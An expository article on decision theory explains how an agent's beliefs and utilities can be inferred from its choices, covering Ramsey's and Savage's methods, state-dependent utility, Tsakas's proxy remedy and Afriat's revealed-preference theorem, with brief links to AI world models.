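# Identifying an agent's beliefs and utilities from behaviour on restricted domains

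## Beliefs, utilities and the choices that reveal them

Inferring an agent's beliefs and values from its behaviour is a problem in decision theory, economics and artificial intelligence. An observer watches an agent (a person, a firm, a piece of software) choose among options and tries to work out how likely the agent thinks various events are and how much it values the results. The observer can see neither directly. A man who carries an umbrella may expect rain, or he may think rain unlikely but hate getting wet.

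Researchers usually assume that an agent weighs the value of each possible result by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey used this assumption to devise a method for measuring belief through bets. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the measurement of value a rigorous basis in 1944, and the statistician Leonard Savage did the same for belief and value together in 1954. Their theorems concern an observer who knows the agent's preferences over an enormous range of options. Real observers see the agent act only on a restricted domain, meaning a limited set of options, events or tasks.

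### States, outcomes and acts

The standard vocabulary is Savage's. A state of the world is one way things might turn out, in all the respects that matter to the decision and lie outside the agent's control. An event, such as rain tomorrow, is a set of states. An outcome is what the agent ends up with, and an act is an option described by the outcome it gives in each state. Here are three acts, with outcomes in money:

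| Act | If it rains | If it does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain | 10 | 0 |
| Sure 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Sure 7 | 7 | 7 |

A lottery differs from an act only in that its outcomes have stated probabilities. A ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.65 is a lottery. The bet on rain is an act, since the agent has to supply the probability of rain.

A preference is a comparison between two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from two conditions on preferences. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two options. Transitivity requires that if the agent ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, the agent also ranks C at least as high as A. On the "revealed preference" view popular among economists, a preference is only a disposition to choose. Most philosophers take it to be a judgement that explains the choice. On their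 view, an observer needs a further step to infer the preference, because a choice may not match the judgement.

The expected utility of an act is the value the agent gets by weighting the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up. If $P(s)$ is the agent's probability for state $s$, and $u(f(s))$ is the utility of the outcome that act $f$ gives in that state, then

$$U(f)=\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)).$$

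If an agent assigns rain a probability of 0.65 and its utility equals the amount of money it receives, a bet that pays 10 if it rains and nothing otherwise has an expected utility of 0.65 × 10 + 0.35 × 0 = 6.5.

### Two representation theorems

A representation theorem proves that if an agent's choices obey certain axioms, they can be described as maximising some expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved one for lotteries, using the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that when B falls between A and C in the ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order. An agent whose preferences meet all four axioms behaves as if it had assigned a number to each outcome and always preferred the lottery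 with the higher expected number. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) points out that this is a striking compression, because one number per outcome encodes preferences over uncountably many lotteries.

This theorem takes the probabilities as given and derives the utilities from preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the method with three holidays. Suppose you like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and you are indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4.

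The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we set Amsterdam to 1 and Cardiff to 5 instead, Bangkok gets 4, and every prediction about your choices stays the same. In general, replacing $u$ by $au+b$, with $a$ positive, turns every expected utility $U$ into $aU+b$, which preserves the order of all the options. So preferences determine utility only up to scale and zero point, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. They do determine the relative size of gaps, so Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on every such scale. Preferences alone don't make it meaningful to say that Cardiff is twice as good as Bangkok, or that you would enjoy Cardiff more than somebody else would.

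Savage did not take probabilities as given. He showed that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, those preferences determine both a utility function (again up to scale and zero point) and a single probability for every event. For example, suppose someone can choose between a prize if a coin lands heads and the same prize if it lands tails. If she picks heads, and does not otherwise care how the coin lands, she must think heads more likely. Savage defined "more likely" by comparisons of this sort, and then gave conditions under which enough of them determine exact probabilities.

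The theorem needs the agent's preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states. In *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides on measuring beliefs, Healy says this is "too many questions" for an experimenter. The theorem also assumes that an outcome is worth the same in every state. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) shows that without this assumption, even complete preference data don't uniquely determine the agent's beliefs.

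According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, the probabilities and utilities derived from an agent's preferences need not be her actual beliefs and desires. Preferences that satisfy the axioms might have little to do with what she thinks, or another formula might match her psychology better. The notes still favour treating the representation as a guide to her real attitudes, on the ground that this best explains why it fits her preferences. That is a reasonable default, but the theorem does not establish it.

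### A bet on rain

Suppose an agent prefers the bet in the table to a sure 6, but prefers a sure 7 to the bet. Write $p$ for its probability of rain. If it maximises expected utility, then

$$u(6) < p\,u(10)+(1-p)\,u(0) < u(7),$$

and rearranging gives

$$\frac{u(6)-u(0)}{u(10)-u(0)} < p < \frac{u(7)-u(0)}{u(10)-u(0)}.$$

If utility is linear in money, $p$ lies between 0.60 and 0.70. If utility is the square root of money, the limits become $\sqrt{0.6}$ and $\sqrt{0.7}$, so $p$ lies between about 0.775 and 0.837, which does not overlap the first interval. An agent with square-root utility gets 77 per cent of the utility of 10 from a sure 6, so it must be more confident of rain before it will give up the 6. If utility is the square of money, $p$ lies between 0.36 and 0.49, so the agent takes the same bet while thinking that rain is less likely than not. If the observer assumes only that more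 money is better, every probability strictly between 0 and 1 fits the two choices.

Once we know an agent's utility function, we can measure her beliefs more precisely by offering her finer choices. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (Neth 2019) reconstructs Ramsey's method this way. If we find a sure sum that the agent values exactly as much as the bet, the inequality above becomes an equation with one unknown. For someone who values money linearly, the probability she assigns to an event is the sum she values exactly as much as a one-dollar bet on it, expressed as a fraction of the dollar.

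Experimenters face the utility problem in practice. Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010), in *Estimating Subjective Probabilities*, asked people to report a probability under a payment rule that penalises the squared error of the report. With 100 dollars at stake, a report of 75 per cent earned 93.75 dollars if the event happened and 43.75 if it did not, whereas a report of 50 per cent earned 75 dollars either way. Someone indifferent to risk does best by reporting her true probability, but a risk-averse person shifts her report towards 50 per cent, where the payment is certain. So if a risk-averse person reports 67 per cent, her actual probability must be higher, by an amount that depends on how risk averse she is. Andersen and colleagues therefore also gave their subjects lotteries with known chances, and estimated attitudes to risk and beliefs together.

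All of this assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Neth describes a hypothetical agent, Bob, who values money linearly and believes a coin is fair, yet will pay no more than 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar on heads, because he gives extra weight to the worse outcome. Ramsey's method returns a probability of 0.1 for heads, when Bob's actual probability is 0.5. Many real people also make choices that no assignment of utilities can reconcile with expected utility. In an example due to the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, yet the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million.

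### Fit, uniqueness and prediction

The rain bet raises three questions that are useful to separate: whether any beliefs and utilities fit the behaviour, whether only one pair fits, and whether the pair will predict what the agent does elsewhere. Varian (1982) made similar distinctions for data on consumer purchases in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showing how to test the data for consistency with utility maximisation, recover the underlying preferences, and forecast demand.

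Rationalising behaviour means finding beliefs and a utility function under which it is optimal. This can be too easy. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), a paper on the beliefs of language models, notes that one can assign utility 1 to whatever action the agent took and 0 to everything else. Any behaviour is then optimal, and the explanation doesn't need beliefs. A good fit is informative only if the observer has ruled out such utility functions, for instance by requiring that utility depend only on money and increase with it. Some behaviour then can't be rationalised. For example, an agent that preferred the rain bet to a sure 7, and a sure 6 to the rain bet, would have to value 6 above 7.

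An agent's beliefs or utilities are identified when only one set of them fits its choices, apart from harmless rescaling. The rain bet with linear utility gives only partial identification, because the choices narrow the probability to a range without fixing it. More bets on rain would shrink that range, but the observer still could not tell whether linear utility was the right assumption. *Compact Securities Markets for Pareto Optimal Reallocation of Risk* (2013) makes the general point that, for an observer who sees only an agent's actions, any one of a continuous family of belief-utility pairs explains them equally well. From monetary bets, such an observer can recover only a blend of the two, which in each state is proportional to the agent's probability for that state times the value to the agent of one more unit of money there. For example, a farmer may think rain and drought equally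 likely but value an extra dollar twice as much in a drought, when she is poor. In small bets, she trades exactly like someone who puts the probability of drought at two thirds and values an extra dollar the same in both cases.

An observer can sometimes predict an agent's choices without identifying its beliefs and utilities. Suppose two agents both make the choices in the rain example, but one has linear utility and a probability of 0.65 for rain, while the other has square-root utility and a probability of 0.80. Both will take the bet on rain over a sure 5, so the observer can predict this choice without knowing which agent is which. But suppose they are offered a choice between 10 if it does *not* rain and a sure 2. The linear agent values this bet at 3.5 and takes it. The square-root agent values it the same as a sure 0.4, so it takes the 2. The observer can't predict this choice from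 the earlier ones, because they fit both agents equally well. For human subjects, the utility function itself may also not carry over to new choices. Healy, in *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, warns that risk aversion varies with the stakes and the domain, so a preference measured in one context is often almost useless for predicting behaviour in another. He advises researchers who want to predict a particular decision to present people with that decision.

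### How a domain can be restricted

An observer's record can fall short of a full set of preferences in several ways, and most real records do so in more than one.

- There may be few options. Someone who offers only sums of money learns nothing about how the agent trades money against health or time.
- The options may depend on few events. Bets on whether it rains are silent about how hard it will rain, and about everything other than the weather.
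- The observer may see only finitely many choices. Two choices put the linear agent's probability in an interval of width 0.10, and a third, against a sure 6.50, would halve it. No finite number of strict preferences of this kind closes the interval completely.
- The observer may see the chosen action without the ranking behind it. If the agent in the rain example picks from all three acts at once, it takes the sure 7. That choice shows that 7 beats the bet, but not that the bet beats 6, so the lower limit of 0.60 disappears and all that remains is a probability below 0.70.
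- The observer may see only a score. An agent's total winnings over a season of bets are compatible with many different sequences of choices, and benchmark scores for AI systems have the same defect.

### Policy, world model and goal

Research on artificial agents uses slightly different terms. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in every situation it can meet. A world model is the agent's explicit or implicit account of what follows from each action, and the agent uses it to form and revise its beliefs about the current state of the world. The goal corresponds to the utility function.

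Knowing two of an agent's policy, goal and world model can help to recover the third. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes the three directions. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the policy and a world model. The paper's own theorem extracts a world model from the policy and the goal. It assumes that the agent is competent, meaning that its success rate falls short of the best possible by no more than a set margin, but does not require preference axioms like Savage's.

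The rain bet has the same structure. An observer who knew the agent's utility function could bound its probability of rain. If the observer knew instead that this probability was 0.65, they could infer that the utility of a sure 6 is less than 65 per cent of the way from the utility of nothing to that of 10, and that the utility of a sure 7 is more than 65 per cent. Many utility functions satisfy both bounds.

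Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains that without further assumptions, we cannot, even in principle, recover both an agent's goal and its world model from its policy alone, because many pairings of the two are consistent with the same behaviour. In Levine's example of a dangerous false belief, a delivery drone's map mislabels a highway as the customer's address, so the drone sets a pizza down in traffic. A drone with a perfect map and the goal of obstructing the highway would fly the same route.

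## What a complete record of preferences fixes and leaves open

Suppose an observer knows an agent's preference between every pair of acts. Nobody will ever have such a record, but it is worth studying because an observer who has seen less cannot settle anything it leaves open.

### Ramsey's method

Ramsey began with an old method of measuring belief, offering someone a bet and seeing the lowest odds she will take. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, describe the faults he saw in it. An extra pound matters less to someone who already has many, so her willingness to bet depends on the stakes as well as the odds. She may also like or dislike betting itself. Ramsey therefore imagined choices among gambles instead of actual bets, and used them to measure first utility and then belief.

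Ramsey needs an "ethically neutral" proposition, meaning one whose truth doesn't matter to the agent in itself, and she must believe it to degree one half. The proposition that a tossed coin lands heads will usually do. To check, we pick two prizes, one better than the other. If she doesn't mind whether the better prize goes with heads or with tails, she thinks heads and tails equally likely.

We can then use the coin to compare differences in utility. Suppose she is indifferent between 4 for certain and a gamble that pays 16 on heads and nothing on tails. Then $u(4)$ is the average of $u(0)$ and $u(16)$, so going from 0 to 4 is worth as much to her as going from 4 to 16. Suppose she is also indifferent between 9 for certain and a gamble that pays 16 on heads and 4 on tails. Then $u(9)$ is halfway between $u(4)$ and $u(16)$. If we set $u(0)=0$ and $u(16)=1$, then $u(4)=1/2$ and $u(9)=3/4$,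 and we can find the rest of the scale with further gambles on the coin.

Now we can measure her belief in anything else. If she is indifferent between 9 for certain and a bet that pays 16 if it rains and nothing otherwise, her probability of rain is 3/4. In general, if she is indifferent between an outcome $m$ for certain and a gamble that gives a better outcome $b$ if $E$ happens and a worse outcome $w$ if it doesn't, then

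$$P(E)=\frac{u(m)-u(w)}{u(b)-u(w)}.$$

This fraction has to be the same whichever outcomes we use, and Ramsey made that an axiom. Gaifman and Liu show that the axiom is algebraically equivalent to the claim that the agent values gambles by expected utility, so Ramsey assumed a good part of what a representation theorem ought to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* adds that his definition presupposes that the probabilities of a proposition and its negation add up to one. In a 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey dropped the psychological reading of these numbers and treated them as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility.

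### What Savage's theorem demands

Savage assumes neither a coin that the agent believes to be fair nor a utility scale, but he needs far more preferences. To get exact probabilities from her choices of which event to bet on, he requires that events can be divided without end. Whenever the agent thinks $E$ more likely than $F$, we must be able to cut the set of all states into finitely many pieces, each so unlikely that $F$ together with any one of them is still less likely than $E$. A long run of coin tosses might provide such pieces, since twenty tosses have more than a million possible sequences. If the pieces are about equally likely, we can bound the probability of rain by counting how many of them it takes to match it, and finer pieces give tighter bounds.

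If the possible states can't be divided finely enough, an agent's preferences don't determine exact probabilities and utilities. In one of Savage's examples, a man is finishing an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies on the table. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. With only two states, a good egg or a rotten one, his preferences restrict the probability that the egg is good and the utilities of the results, but they don't determine either.

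Savage also assumes that every outcome has a constant act, which produces that outcome in every state. For the omelet, this means an act that yields a good six-egg omelet even when the sixth egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu object that the cook has to take such a miracle seriously enough to rank it against using the saucer, which requires more than imagining it. In another of Savage's examples, a woman who bought a tennis racket instead of a bathing suit sits on the beach while her friends swim, and the theorem requires her to rank acts in which she has the refreshing swim anyway.

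Gaifman and Liu set out to weaken these demands. Savage's proof halves an event by splitting it into two parts and a leftover, then repeatedly sharing out most of the leftover, so that each leftover is at most half as likely as the one before. To remove the leftover completely, he joins infinitely many parts into a single event, so he has to assume that every infinite sequence of events combines into a further event. He admitted that this might seem "peculiar", since he did not require probabilities to add up over infinite sequences. Gaifman and Liu stop after finitely many splits. They show that the leftovers are by then so unlikely that adding them all to one part still leaves the parts nearly equal. This is enough to give a unique probability. The agent now needs preferences about only as many events as there are whole numbers, whereas Savage needed at least as many as there are points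 on a line. Some agents who meet the weaker conditions have no event with a probability of exactly one half, so Ramsey's method, which starts from such an event, cannot be applied to them.

Gaifman and Liu also need only two constant acts, such as one that gives a small prize in every state and one that gives nothing in every state. Suppose these have utilities 1 and 0, and the cook thinks the sixth egg is good with probability 0.8. We offer him a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and nothing otherwise. If he likes this exactly as much as winning the small prize when the egg is good and two fair coins both land heads, which has probability 0.2, then the omelet has a utility of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. He never has to consider an omelet made with a rotten egg. The method handles only acts with finitely many outcomes, which Gaifman and Liu consider enough for any real decision. It still derives probabilities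 by comparing bets that attach the same two prizes to different events, so it assumes that a prize is worth as much in one state as in another.

### Rescaling beliefs and utilities

If utility can depend on the state, write $u(s,x)$ for the utility of outcome $x$ in state $s$. The expected utility of an act $f$ is then

$$U(f)=\sum_s p(s)\,u(s,f(s)).$$

The sum depends only on the products $p(s)u(s,\cdot)$, so it stays the same if we multiply each $p(s)$ by a positive number $k(s)$ and divide $u(s,\cdot)$ by the same number. We can choose these factors freely as long as the new probabilities $p(s)k(s)$ add up to one.

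Take an agent who thinks rain as likely as not. If we multiply her probability of rain by 1.6 and her probability of dry weather by 0.4, her beliefs change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2). To compensate, we multiply the utility of every outcome by 0.625 when it rains and by 2.5 when it is dry:

| | Rain | Dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original beliefs** | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Utility of act A | 10 | 4 | 7 |
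| Utility of act B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Rescaled beliefs** | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Utility of act A | 6.25 | 10 | 7 |
| Utility of act B | 3.75 | 15 | 6 |

All other acts keep their expected utility too. So no choice can distinguish an agent who thinks rain has a 50 per cent chance from one who thinks it has an 80 per cent chance but cares four times as much about what she gets in dry weather. The same goes for any other pair of positive probabilities. All the complete record establishes about her beliefs is that she gives positive probability to any state in which she cares what she gets.

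Savage gets a single probability by assuming that the agent's utility function is state-independent, meaning the same in every state. His axioms require her to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, and to choose which event to bet on regardless of the prize. If she meets them, exactly one probability goes with a state-independent utility function. But the rescaled utilities represent the same preferences, so they fit the axioms too, and none of her preferences can confirm that her utility is state-independent. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows that Ramsey's method has the same problem. An agent who doesn't mind whether the better prize goes with heads or tails might think heads has a probability of 1/3 and care twice as much about prizes when the coin lands heads. Calling the coin ethically neutral helps only if we already know that she cares about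 prizes equally either way.

In 1990 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed that the beliefs inferred from an agent's bets can depend on the currency of the bets. Their example, which Baccelli condenses, has two currencies whose exchange rate varies with the state. Suppose a crown will be worth one dollar if the government wins an election and two dollars if it loses. An agent whose dollar bets imply that the two outcomes are equally likely will bet in crowns as if the government had only a one in three chance of winning, because a crown is worth twice as much if it loses. Both sets of bets satisfy Savage's axioms. An observer will therefore put the agent's probability of a government win at one half if they assume that a dollar has constant value, or at one third if they assume that a crown does.

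The economist Robert Aumann raised this problem with Savage by letter, and Savage replied that it was serious but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". *Belief identification by proxy*, by Elias Tsakas, adapts the example from their exchange. A man is paralysed, and his wife doesn't know whether he will recover. She is risk-neutral, but money is worth more to her if he recovers. We observe that she is indifferent between buying and not buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. With the insurance, she loses $10,000 if he recovers and gains $90,000 if he doesn't. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must put his chance of recovery at 90 per cent. If it is worth 81 times as much when he recovers, she must put his chance at 10 per cent. Paying her for an accurate report doesn't solve the problem. Under a squared-error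 rule like the one Andersen and colleagues used, if she believes his chance is 10 per cent and a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he recovers, she does best to report 90 per cent.

Whether this matters depends on what the observer wants the belief for. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, reports an early view among theorists that state-independent utility is only a convenient normalisation, since every rescaled version predicts the same choices among acts. He answers that people often want beliefs for purposes other than predicting those choices. An investor who asks an estate agent about future house prices wants to use the forecast herself and doesn't care which houses the agent would buy. Psychologists who study wishful thinking need to know whether partisans really expect their candidate to win, or only bet that way because money would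 mean more to them after a victory.

### Adding a proxy

Tsakas's remedy adds a second uncertain fact, the proxy, which the agent doesn't care about once the state is fixed. Suppose the husband is in a drug trial without knowing it, and his wife knows that he was equally likely to get the drug or a placebo. She cares whether he recovers, but in either case she doesn't care which of the two he took. So we can ask her how likely it is that he took the drug, supposing he recovers, and pay her for accuracy only if he does recover. If he recovers, a dollar is worth the same to her whichever he took, so she has no reason to misreport her belief. Then we ask the same question supposing he stays paralysed.

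Say she answers 0.80 and 0.40. If $\lambda$ is her overall probability that he recovers, her answers have to average out to the known 50 per cent:

$$0.80\lambda+0.40(1-\lambda)=0.50,$$

which gives $\lambda=0.25$. All her joint probabilities follow:

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The figure of 0.25 partly reflects her hope that he is on a drug that works. Her belief before anyone mentioned a trial comes from the placebo row, where he recovers with probability 0.05/0.50, or 10 per cent. From that belief and her insurance choice, we can infer that she values money 81 times as much if he recovers as if he doesn't.

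*Belief identification by proxy* proves a general version of this for any finite number of states. It uses four conditions.

- The agent has no stake in the proxy once the state is given. This would fail if the drug had lasting side effects.
- Some result of the proxy leaves her original belief unchanged. In the trial this is the placebo, and the condition would fail if she thought that a placebo helps.
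- Her probability for the proxy agrees with a publicly known figure, here 50 per cent.
- The proxy is informative enough. With two states, this means only that her answers to the two questions differ. If she had said 0.50 both times, every value of $\lambda$ would solve the equation. With more states, the proxy needs at least as many possible values as there are states, and no state's answers may be a weighted sum of the answers for the others.

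If the no-stake, unchanged-belief and known-figure conditions hold, the choices identify her belief if and only if the proxy is informative enough. Choices can test only whether it is informative enough, and only if we assume that she has no stake in it. Tsakas's method therefore still relies on untestable assumptions, but the analyst can choose a proxy for which they are believable, much as an econometrician chooses an instrumental variable. This helps in the wife's case because it is much easier to accept that she doesn't care which pill he took than that she doesn't care whether he recovers. The results can be sensitive to small changes in her answers, though. If she had answered 0.45 instead of 0.40, the calculated values would have dropped to about 0.14 for $\lambda$ and about 6 per cent for her original belief, and the error grows as her two answers get closer together.

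If there is no trial, a gene that half of all men carry, and that doctors know to be associated with recovery, would also work. Her original belief is then the overall 25 per cent, since she held it without knowing whether her husband has the gene, so the analyst has to think carefully about which result leaves her belief unchanged. The analyst can also build a proxy by asking a group of doctors whether the husband will recover, and putting a green ball in an urn for each who says yes and a red ball for each who says no. The analyst then adds some meaningless balls, half of them green and half red, draws a ball, shows the wife that it is green, and tells her what share of the green balls came from doctors. The proxy is whether this ball came from a doctor. She has to believe that the doctors' predictions are somewhat informative, but the analyst doesn't have to know how reliable she thinks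 they are. Tsakas concludes that one can essentially always construct a suitable proxy. The method requires people to reason correctly about conditional probabilities, and many don't. Tsakas suggests using other data to estimate how a person departs from Bayes' rule, and correcting her answers accordingly.

Earlier remedies rely on more unusual kinds of data. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) assumes that the agent also has preferences over lotteries whose prizes combine a state and an outcome, such as "he recovers and you get $100". Together with her preferences among acts, these yield a subjective probability even when utility varies with the state. But the observer can't award a recovery as a prize, so he has to rely on hypothetical choices. In 1999 Edi Karni proposed a payment scheme that recovers beliefs approximately, but the error approaches zero only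 as the payments grow without limit.

### When probabilities vary with the act

The economist Jacques Drèze had found a different solution in 1961, for agents who can influence which state comes about. Baccelli rejects later writers' claims that this is the only way to identify beliefs from choices and that the problem is equally serious for every theory of choice under uncertainty.

Consider a student who can raise her chance of passing an exam from 0.5 to 0.8 by working. To keep things simple, assume that work costs her nothing. If she has bet on passing, she works, and if she has bet on failing, she doesn't. Now try to rescale her beliefs. Whatever factors we apply to passing and failing, her probabilities must still add up to one whether or not she works:

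$$0.5\,k_{\text{pass}}+0.5\,k_{\text{fail}}=1,\qquad 0.8\,k_{\text{pass}}+0.2\,k_{\text{fail}}=1.$$

Both factors must equal 1. With the factors 1.6 and 0.4 from the rain example, the rescaled probabilities add up to 1 when her chance of passing is 0.5, but to 1.36 when it is 0.8. More generally, Baccelli proves that no rescaling is possible if the agent's acts produce as many linearly independent probability distributions as there are states.

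An agent's probabilities can vary with the act even if she has no influence over anything. Under maxmin expected utility, an agent who is unsure of the probabilities considers a range of them and judges each act by the least favourable. If she thinks the chance of rain is between 0.5 and 0.8, she values a bet on rain as if the chance were 0.5, and a bet on dry weather as if the chance of dry weather were 0.2. These are the same two sets of probabilities as the student's, so the same equations rule out rescaling, and her choices identify her whole range.

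Baccelli doesn't claim that this argument solves the problem. It assumes that utility doesn't vary with the act in any given state, because otherwise we could rescale separately for each act. This assumption is weaker than Savage's but of the same kind. The range that we recover may also reflect the agent's dislike of uncertainty as much as her beliefs. And the argument doesn't narrow down the beliefs of agents who maximise expected utility. Choices therefore reveal the most about the beliefs of people who depart from expected utility, which is awkward for anyone who regards it as the standard of rationality.

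### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended another rule, risk-weighted expected utility, which adds a function $r$ for the agent's attitude to risk. List the possible outcomes of a gamble from worst to best as $x_1,\dots,x_n$. The agent counts the worst outcome in full, and then adds each improvement on it, weighted by $r$ of the probability of doing at least that well:

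$$\mathrm{REU}=u(x_1)+\sum_{j=2}^{n} r\big(P(x_j\text{ or better})\big)\,\big(u(x_j)-u(x_{j-1})\big).$$

The function $r$ is continuous and rises from 0 for an impossible event to 1 for a certain one. If $r(p)=p$, the formula reduces to expected utility. If $r(p)=p^2$, the agent gives less weight to improvements that are not certain, which is enough to explain the choices in Allais's example. Suppose winning nothing has utility 0, one million dollars has utility 1 and five million has utility 1.5. A certain million is worth 1, while a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of at least one million, including a 10 per cent chance of five million, is worth $0.99^2+0.1^2\times 0.5$, or about 0.985, so the agent takes the certain million. But an 11 per cent chance of one million is worth 0.0121 and a 10 per cent chance of five million is worth 0.015, so between these she chooses the chance of five million.

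An observer who uses the wrong rule can misread an agent's beliefs. Neth's Bob, who pays at most 10 cents for a dollar on heads, has $r(0.5)=0.1$. In his case Ramsey's method measures $r(P(E))$, which mixes belief with attitude to risk. An observer who knows that Bob values money linearly can detect the mistake by also offering him a dollar on tails. Bob will pay only 10 cents for that bet too, whereas an expected-utility maximiser who values money linearly and gives heads a probability of 0.1 would pay up to 90. An observer who doesn't know that Bob values money linearly can still fit both prices with expected utility, by supposing that he thinks the coin fair and that 10 cents is worth half as much to him as a dollar. To refute that, the observer needs choices like those in Allais's example.

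Neth shows how to separate belief from attitude to risk when we already know the utility function. Suppose an agent doesn't mind which of $n$ lottery tickets carries the prize. Whatever her attitude to risk, she must think all the tickets equally likely to win, because $r$ gives equal weight only to equal probabilities. She therefore gives probability $k/n$ to the event that one of the first $k$ tickets wins, and we can find $r(k/n)$ from the sure sum that she values as much as a bet on that event. We can then find her probability of rain by comparing bets on rain with bets on tickets. If she prefers a bet on rain to a bet on 64 tickets out of 100, but prefers a bet on 66 tickets to a bet on rain, her probability of rain lies between 0.64 and 0.66. Finding the exact probability may take infinitely many comparisons, and the method assumes that a prize is worth the same to her whether or not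 it rains.

Even a complete record can leave the decision rule open. Baccelli points out that Drèze's model, in which the agent can influence the state, is behaviourally indistinguishable from maxmax expected utility, in which she has no influence but judges each act by the most favourable probabilities in her range. The student values a bet on passing as if her chance of passing were 0.8, and a bet on failing as if her chance of failing were 0.5. All her preferences among acts are consistent both with her working only if she has money on passing and with her having no influence on the result but being optimistic about every bet.

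## What a finite set of choices fixes

Economists usually work with a list of what somebody bought and at what prices, which is much less than a complete record of preferences. In 1938 Paul Samuelson found a condition that such a list must meet if the buyer has stable preferences. In 1967 Sydney Afriat worked out exactly which finite lists are consistent with maximising a utility function.

### Afriat's theorem

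A shopper spends 24 coins a week on apples and bread. In week one an apple costs 1 coin and a loaf costs 4, and she buys 4 apples and 5 loaves. In week two an apple costs 4 and a loaf costs 1, and she buys 5 apples and 4 loaves. The week-two basket would have cost 21 coins in week one, so she could have bought it and had 3 coins left for more food. She must therefore like the week-one basket better. But the week-one basket would also have cost 21 coins in week two, so by the same reasoning she must like the week-two basket better. If more food is always better, no utility function makes both purchases optimal.

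The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) extends this test to any number of purchases. When a shopper buys a basket, she reveals that she likes it at least as much as any other basket she could have afforded at the time. Since preferences are transitive, these comparisons can form chains. Write $x_s$ for the basket she bought on occasion $s$ and $q_s$ for the prices she faced. GARP requires that whenever a chain runs from $x_t$ to $x_s$,

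$$q_s\cdot x_t \ge q_s\cdot x_s.$$

Otherwise she could have had a basket at least as good as $x_s$ with money left over.

Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function makes every purchase optimal. (A function is concave if a mixture of two baskets is always worth at least the corresponding average of their values.) Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, a proposal to run tests like this on language models, sets out the inequalities that link the two conditions. We look for a utility level $u_t$ and a positive number $\lambda_t$ for each purchase, such that for every pair of purchases

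$$u_s \le u_t+\lambda_t\, q_t\cdot(x_s-x_t).$$

Here $\lambda_t$ is the value of an extra coin on occasion $t$. If such numbers exist, we can build a utility function from them by giving each basket $x$ the smallest value of $u_t+\lambda_t\,q_t\cdot(x-x_t)$ over all the purchases.

Many other functions usually fit too. Suppose that at the same prices the shopper had bought 12 apples and 3 loaves in week one, and 3 apples and 12 loaves in week two. Each basket would have cost 51 coins in the other week, more than she could afford, so the purchases pass the test. One utility function that fits is the number of apples times the number of loaves. Afriat's construction gives another, the smaller of $a+4b$ and $4a+b$ for $a$ apples and $b$ loaves. Her purchases don't determine which of these functions is hers, so they don't determine whether she would trade the week-one basket for 5 apples and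 5 loaves. Under the first function, the old and new baskets have utilities 36 and 25, so she would keep the old one. Under the second, they have utilities 24 and 25, so she would switch.

This theorem depends on the assumption that more is better. Without it, any purchases would fit a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets. Assuming concavity adds no further restriction, because if any increasing utility function fits the purchases, a concave one does too. No list of purchases can therefore show that a shopper's utility isn't concave.

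### Bounds on a belief

Purchases of food reveal nothing about beliefs. To learn about those, we need goods that pay off differently in different states. Take two securities, one that pays 1 if it rains and another that pays 1 if it stays dry. An investor who thinks rain has probability $p$ divides her budget between $x_R$ units of the rain security, at price $q_R$, and $x_D$ units of the dry security, at price $q_D$. She maximises

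$$p\,u(x_R)+(1-p)\,u(x_D).$$

If she has chosen well and holds some of each, the last coin she spends on either security must add the same expected utility. Otherwise she could gain by moving money from one to the other. So

$$\frac{p\,u'(x_R)}{q_R}=\frac{(1-p)\,u'(x_D)}{q_D},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{q_R}{q_D}\cdot\frac{u'(x_D)}{u'(x_R)},$$

where $u'(x)$ is her marginal utility, the value of a little more money when she already has $x$.

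The observer sees the prices but not the marginal utilities. But if the agent holds equal amounts of the two securities, her marginal utilities are equal and cancel. So if she holds equal amounts at prices of 3 to 2, she puts the odds of rain at 3 to 2, a probability of 0.6, whatever her utility function is.

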